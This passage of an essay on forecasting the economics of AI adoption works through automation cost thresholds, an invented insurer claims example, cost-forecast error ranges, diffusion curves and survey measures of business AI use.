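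They also checked their measures against unemployment risk by occupation from 2010 to 2020. The measures explained 10.9% of the variation, slightly more than the best earlier measure at 10.7%. This is weak support, because people lose jobs for many reasons and the check included no data on whether any firm had adopted computer vision.

The most serious objection is that general-purpose models may need no training for a particular task, which would spare a firm the data cost and much of the engineering cost. Svanberg and colleagues reply that their estimates already assume a firm starts from a general model and adapts it. Better general models would lower the cost of adaptation, and the projections of falling system cost already include that effect. They doubt that general models will replace specialised ones entirely, because much of the necessary data is private. One manufacturer they studied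 wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, and no outside developer would have had enough labelled pictures of those parts. They also expect rising training costs to slow the progress of general models.

The point about private data still holds, but a firm does not always need to train a model on that data. It may be able to give a current model its parts catalogue along with the customer's photograph. Someone still has to prepare the catalogue and test the results, though that costs much less than collecting millions of labelled images. Prices for general models have kept falling at any given level of performance, without the expected slowdown.

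Li and colleagues answer the objection similarly. They accept that a general model is good enough for some tasks but argue that many others need further investment. Their experiments, however, used models with at most 88 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They acknowledge that a very large model would "trivially achieve full automation" of tasks with a reasonable number of categories, but they left such models out because most industrial vision tasks are simple and a firm would not train a huge model for one of them. But if a supplier has already trained one for other purposes, the firm can use it without paying to train it.

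Newer evidence from language models shows how small the model bill can be when a firm doesn't train its own model. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models as substitutes for paid participants in online experiments. One model answered 78% of tasks correctly at 3 cents per task, and the best models reached 82.5% for less than 25 cents. The last 4.5 points therefore raise the cost per task up to eightfold, but the extra 22 cents are worth paying whenever a wrong answer costs more than about $5. The paper calls the cost barrier "already negligible", which is true only of the model bill.

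### How the 23% entered forecasts for all AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23% in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, one of the best-known cautious forecasts of AI's economic effects. The paper estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) by at most 0.66% over ten years. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, roughly 20%, by the share of those tasks worth automating, 23%. The result is 4.6% of all tasks, close to the roughly 5% that MIT Sloan attributes to Acemoglu. Multiplying that share by the average cost saving gives the productivity gain.

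The forecast thus applies a figure for custom-built vision systems, each serving one firm, to AI in general. With everything else unchanged, replacing the 23% with the 49% from the small-team case would raise the productivity gain to about 1.4%, and replacing it with the 88% for shared systems would raise the gain to about 2.5%. Suppliers already sell language models as shared services, so the 23% is a poor default for them, though the 88% remains an upper limit.

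Language models also apply to far more work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) collected workers' ratings of AI output for 6,648 O*NET tasks, about 16 times as many as the vision studies covered. Researchers had selected these tasks from those on which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%. The vision studies' small shares of total pay, 1.6% in the first and less than 4% in the second, are therefore not an upper bound on the effect of language models.

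### If building a system costs almost nothing

The threshold rule would still apply if build costs collapsed, because it only compares two costs. There would also still be a minimum viable scale, as long as some yearly fixed cost remained. If the bakery's system cost nothing to build but needed $242,840 of maintenance a year, the bakery would need about 84 bakers to justify it, or 43 with the small team's maintenance of $122,840. With five bakers, it would adopt the system only if the total yearly cost, including cameras, support and testing, fell below about $14,000.

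The percentages and dates no longer hold, because both the 23% and the 10.8% are based on systems that cost millions of dollars over five years, and the projections start from the same costs.

Adoption stays slow and linear only while fixed costs matter. If a supplier charges purely by the task and customers have almost no set-up costs, small and large firms alike need only compare the price per task with the cost of labour. When the price drops below that cost, adoption becomes worthwhile at the same time for all firms with similar wages and standards. A forecaster who expects AI to remove fixed costs should therefore expect sudden jumps in adoption, task by task, instead of a steady spread from large firms to small ones.

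Without a fixed cost, even small savings can justify some use. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* estimated that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on 73% of 2,017 tasks for which people use Claude. People also used it for the other 27%, where the estimated savings were smaller. But some tasks with large predicted savings had little or no use, so a low price and a useful model do not always lead to adoption.

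Partial automation also persists with a rented general model. People keep part of the work because the model still makes mistakes that are expensive to find or to leave uncorrected, whereas in the vision studies they keep it because training a more accurate model costs too much.

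## Assembling a forecast and checking it against adoption

An insurer handles 200,000 simple claims a year by hand, at $12 each, and is considering an AI agent that would draft every settlement for a handler to review. The figures in this example are invented and replace those in the earlier examples. The example starts with the cost of the model and ends with the number of insurers likely to use such a system.

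### One insurer's costs

Running the model costs 60 cents per claim. Integration costs $1.5 million, which over the system's expected three-year life is $500,000 a year, or $2.50 per claim. Upkeep, evaluation and compliance cost $600,000 a year, or $3.00 per claim. Reviewing a draft takes $2.00 of a handler's time. Handlers redo 15% of claims from scratch at $12 each, which adds an average of $1.80 per claim. The deployed system cost is $9.90 per claim, so the insurer saves $2.10 per claim, or $420,000 a year.

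| Cost per claim | 200,000 claims | Same, model ten times cheaper | Same, fixed costs halved and 5% redone | 20,000 claims, own system | 20,000 claims, shared service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.60 | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.60 | In the fee |
| Supplier's fee | None | None | None | None | $4.00 |
| Integration | $2.50 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $25.00 | $1.00 |
| Upkeep, evaluation, compliance | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $30.00 | $1.50 |
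| Review | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Redoing claims | $1.80 | $1.80 | $0.60 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| **Total** | **$9.90** | **$9.36** | **$5.41** | **$59.40** | **$10.30** |
| Break-even claims per year | 145,000 | 135,000 | 59,000 | 145,000 | 12,000 |

If the model becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by only 5%, to $9.36. The saving per claim before fixed costs rises from $7.60 to $8.14, so with fixed costs of $1.1 million a year, the break-even volume (the minimum viable scale) falls from about 145,000 claims to about 135,000. Under the threshold rule, only insurers with claim volumes between those two figures gain a reason to adopt.

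Halving the fixed costs and cutting redone claims to 5% as well brings the total to $5.41. Of the $4.49 saved since the start, 54 cents comes from the lower model price. Progress in AI may account for more than that, because the insurer would probably need a better model to redo fewer claims, but a forecaster who watches only prices will miss this progress because it appears in the error rate. Keeping the system for five years instead of three would save $1.00 per claim, more than a free model would.

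The assumption most worth testing is that handlers will have to redo 15% of claims. If they had to redo more than 32.5%, the system would cost more than manual work even at 200,000 claims a year. A trial on 300 old claims would measure the rate to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 15% from 32.5% before the insurer spends $1.5 million.

An insurer with 20,000 claims would pay $59.40 per claim for the same system, five times the cost of manual work. Even with a cheaper model, half the fixed costs and fewer redone claims, it would pay about $30. It could instead buy from a supplier that charges $4.00 per claim, model included. If the insurer spends $60,000 on set-up, spread over three years, and $30,000 a year on its own testing and compliance, the total cost is $10.30 per claim and the break-even volume is 12,000 claims. A fall in token prices would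 lower the supplier's fee by 60 cents at most, and the supplier may keep the saving until a competitor undercuts it. For small insurers, when such a service becomes available matters far more than the token price.

### Putting ranges on the rates

To project these costs, a forecaster gives each item a rate of change and a range. For the model, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to calculate the range. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year brings the average change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 that had clearly improved, and forecast each one's cost from past dates using only the five preceding yearly changes. That produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Their formula described the errors well:

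expected squared error = K̂² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

As in the earlier formula for Moore's law, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes. The new fraction is there because K̂, the standard deviation of those changes, is itself an estimate. It doubles the expected squared error with five yearly changes and adds 29% with ten. With three or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer. Epoch AI's price record for GPT-4's level of performance starts in March 2023, so AI forecasters have barely more than three yearly changes and have to take an estimate of volatility from other technologies.

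Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Their fitted line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly fall in the logarithm of cost

The line gives a K of 0.41 for a price that falls 40% a year, which is close to the 0.38 of DRAM memory chips. It gives a K of almost 2 for a price that falls 13-fold a year, but that rate is far outside the data. DNA sequencing had the fastest price decline in the set, at about 57% a year.

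If the insurer's model cost fell 40% a year, it would drop from 60 cents to 13 cents after three years. With five past changes and a K̂ of 0.41, the 90% range runs from 2 cents to 87 cents. Across that range, the insurer's total varies only from $9.32 to $10.17 if the other items stay constant. Measuring how long handlers spend on each review would therefore improve the forecast more than a better price series would.

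The true range is probably wider still. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that a year of unusually fast cost decline tends to precede another. If half of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, the expected squared error three years ahead rises by nearly half. Averaging the forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law does not reduce the error much. Lafond and colleagues found that when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction.

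Overhead has no long price series, so the range for its yearly decline has to come from comparable costs. The history of business software suggests zero to 15%. At those rates, the insurer's fixed costs of $5.50 per claim would be between $3.38 and $5.50 after three years.

Way and colleagues show how to combine such ranges into a range for the total. They made probabilistic forecasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, each conditional on how much of the technology the world deploys, and worked out how the uncertainty affected the cost of the whole energy system in three scenarios. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continued use of fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. A forecaster can do the same for the insurer by drawing a value for each item from its range, adding the values, and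 repeating this thousands of times.

If the same cause affects several items, their draws should be correlated. Suppose the model costs 6 cents, the fixed costs are equally likely to halve or stay the same, and the share of redone claims is equally likely to fall to 5% or stay at 15%. If the two are unrelated, the insurer has a 25% chance of a total below $6. If better models drive both, so that they improve together or not at all, the chance is 50%. The average total is $7.39 either way, so a forecaster who reports only the average would miss the difference.

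### From worthwhile to widespread

Firms do not adopt a technology the moment it pays. The classic study is Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which tracked how American farmers took up higher-yielding seed. Griliches fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids:

share = C / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

C is the final share, b is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half of C. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes 4.4/b years. Iowa farmers took about four years. Alabama farmers started roughly a decade later than those in Iowa. Griliches traced the late starts to seed companies, which had to breed a separate hybrid for each region and began with the most profitable markets. Speed and final share depended on how much farmers gained. Like the Alabama farmers, the small insurer that needs a shared service is waiting for suppliers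 to reach its market.

Edwin Mansfield found longer delays among large firms in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), which covered 12 innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The time it took for half of the firms to introduce an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and required less investment. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries began adopting a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. That figure measures when a technology arrives in a country, so Mansfield's is a better guide to how firms behave once a product is on sale.

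Suppose AI claims handling would save money for 60% of insurers, and 5% of those insurers already use it. If their adoption follows the logistic curve and reaches half of them after 7.8 years, 14% of them will use it after three years and 26% after five, or 8% and 15% of all insurers. A forecaster who applied only the threshold rule would ignore this delay and predict 60% immediately.

Rapid improvement can delay adoption. Before integration costs, AI saves the large insurer $920,000 a year. If it expects the $1.5 million integration cost to halve next year, waiting would save $750,000 but lose $920,000, so it should adopt now. An insurer with 150,000 claims would lose only $540,000 by waiting, so it should wait even though adopting now would be profitable.

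AI could spread faster than the innovations Mansfield studied because a subscription requires little investment. It could also spread more slowly in work where a customer or regulator has to accept the result. The adoption record since 2023 provides a rough test.

### What surveys of use measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. The latest figure is 25.0% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

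If every firm will eventually use AI, a logistic curve through 18% of firms in December 2025 and 25% in December 2026 takes about ten and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. It reaches 54% in December 2029, or 46% if only 60% of firms will ever use AI. Two points are little evidence for a curve, but its forecast of 29% for mid-2027 is close to the 28.2% of firms that expect to be using AI by then.

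Firms have been fairly good at such short forecasts. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 9% of firms in early 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and that use by the end of June was in line with that. Lately their forecasts have been too low, and use in December 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier.

AI use by firm size partly fits the idea that fixed costs favour large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated averages up to early October 2026. Use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 27.9% among those with 50 to 99, and 21.1% among those with five to nine. But it was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees than among those with five to nine. This may be because a freelancer with a chatbot subscription has almost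 no fixed cost. Large firms also have more people who might use AI, so they would more often report using it even if fixed costs didn't matter.

Surveys of AI adoption that sound alike can produce very different figures. Allen compares estimates for late 2025 in which 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that had adopted AI. The first figure comes from the Census Bureau and the last from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the surveys count different things. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce.

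That reason explains only a small part of the gap between the figures for firms and executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's data by employment, which raised the 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Most of the remaining difference must come from the wording of the questions, the samples and the people who answered. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms in the Census survey may count only substantial use.

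Payment records give an even higher figure. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, and these firms are not a random sample of American businesses.

Most use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, and that two thirds rely on it only to assist with tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup data showing that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a separate study that also involved Gallup, in which 28% used it at least weekly.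 *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives estimates from a national tracker that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that only 6.3% of all work hours involved it.

None of these figures can confirm a forecast about claims handling, because they count an insurer as a user even if its staff only draft emails with a chatbot. McKinsey's 2026 survey is more useful because it covered agents in each part of a business. Only 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and more than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the typical small firm is probably further behind.

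Short-term changes in these series can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling at large American companies. Under the broader question, use by those companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. On 19 October the Bureau changed the wording again, from artificial intelligence to "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order, so the December figure is not strictly comparable with figures from before the change.

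### Revenue, profit and the record of past forecasts

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms that use AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

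Forecasts of capability were also too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and almost everyone else expected too little. Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued.

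The record is less one-sided on economic effects. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd accepts that they were right. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The scores therefore support assuming faster growth in what models can do and how much customers spend on them, but not raising every number in an adoption forecast by the same amount. The scores also cover a single period in which one surprise, the continued fast pace, affected most of the questions, so many misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they seem.

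Customers' measured gains are much smaller than this revenue might suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share reporting any effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at about 37%. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

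Accounting is one reason high spending can coexist with little measured profit. If the large insurer records the whole integration cost in its first year, AI lowers that year's profit by $580,000, then raises it by $920,000 in each of the next two. An executive surveyed in the first year would correctly report no gain, although the project earns $1.26 million over three years. When many firms are in their first year, total spending is high but most of the profit has yet to be recorded.

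Saved time also affects profit only if it lowers costs or raises revenue. Time savings are 2.2% of all work hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour spent with AI, according to the tracker Nordqvist describes. If claims handlers finish earlier but the insurer keeps the same staff and settles the same number of claims, its costs do not fall. If every insurer saves money and competition lowers premiums, customers receive the gain. The time savings are also concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers account for more than half of the hours saved, while 55% do not use AI regularly. A few departments can therefore save enough time to justify a large AI bill even if the company's overall profit hardly changes.

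The sums are also small compared with the economy. Lichtenberg reports that AI hardware investment in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn worldwide would be 0.3% of that. Companies worldwide are spending over $1 trillion on AI-related capital investment in 2026, but this spending reflects what suppliers expect to sell later, not what customers have gained so far.

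A less favourable explanation fits the same data. Many deployments may be unprofitable, and firms may continue them because competitors do or because they expect better models. FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that operating costs are already limiting AI use at several companies in McKinsey's survey, even though most organisations plan to invest more. Researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years to tell the explanations apart. If the accounting explanation is right, firms in their third year with a system should report higher profits than firms in their first.

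### Common errors and their signs

A forecaster can catch many mistakes before the forecast date, for instance by running the method from a past year and comparing the result with actual adoption. Someone who in December 2025 expected business use to grow in proportion to the fall in token prices would have predicted that nearly every firm would use AI within a year or two. Use actually rose by seven percentage points in the first year.

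| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Applying the token price's rate of decline to the whole system | The total falls below today's overhead, and the forecast gives no reason why overhead would fall |
| Counting the same progress as both a lower price and fewer mistakes | The forecast combines the price of a cheap model with the error rate of the best one |
| Giving every firm the same volume of work | All firms adopt in the same year, although the system has large fixed costs |
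| Ignoring how long the system lasts | The cost per claim stays the same when its life changes from three years to five |
| Treating "worthwhile" as "adopted" | Run from a past year, the method gives far more use today than surveys find |
| Joining series that measure different things | Use jumps in the month when the question, the sample or the unit changed |
| Setting ranges too narrow | Clearly more than one result in ten falls outside the 90% ranges |
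| Treating AI companies' revenue as their customers' savings | One series supports both the spending forecast and the profit forecast |
| Keeping overhead constant out of habit | Recorded staff time per claim falls while the forecast stays flat |
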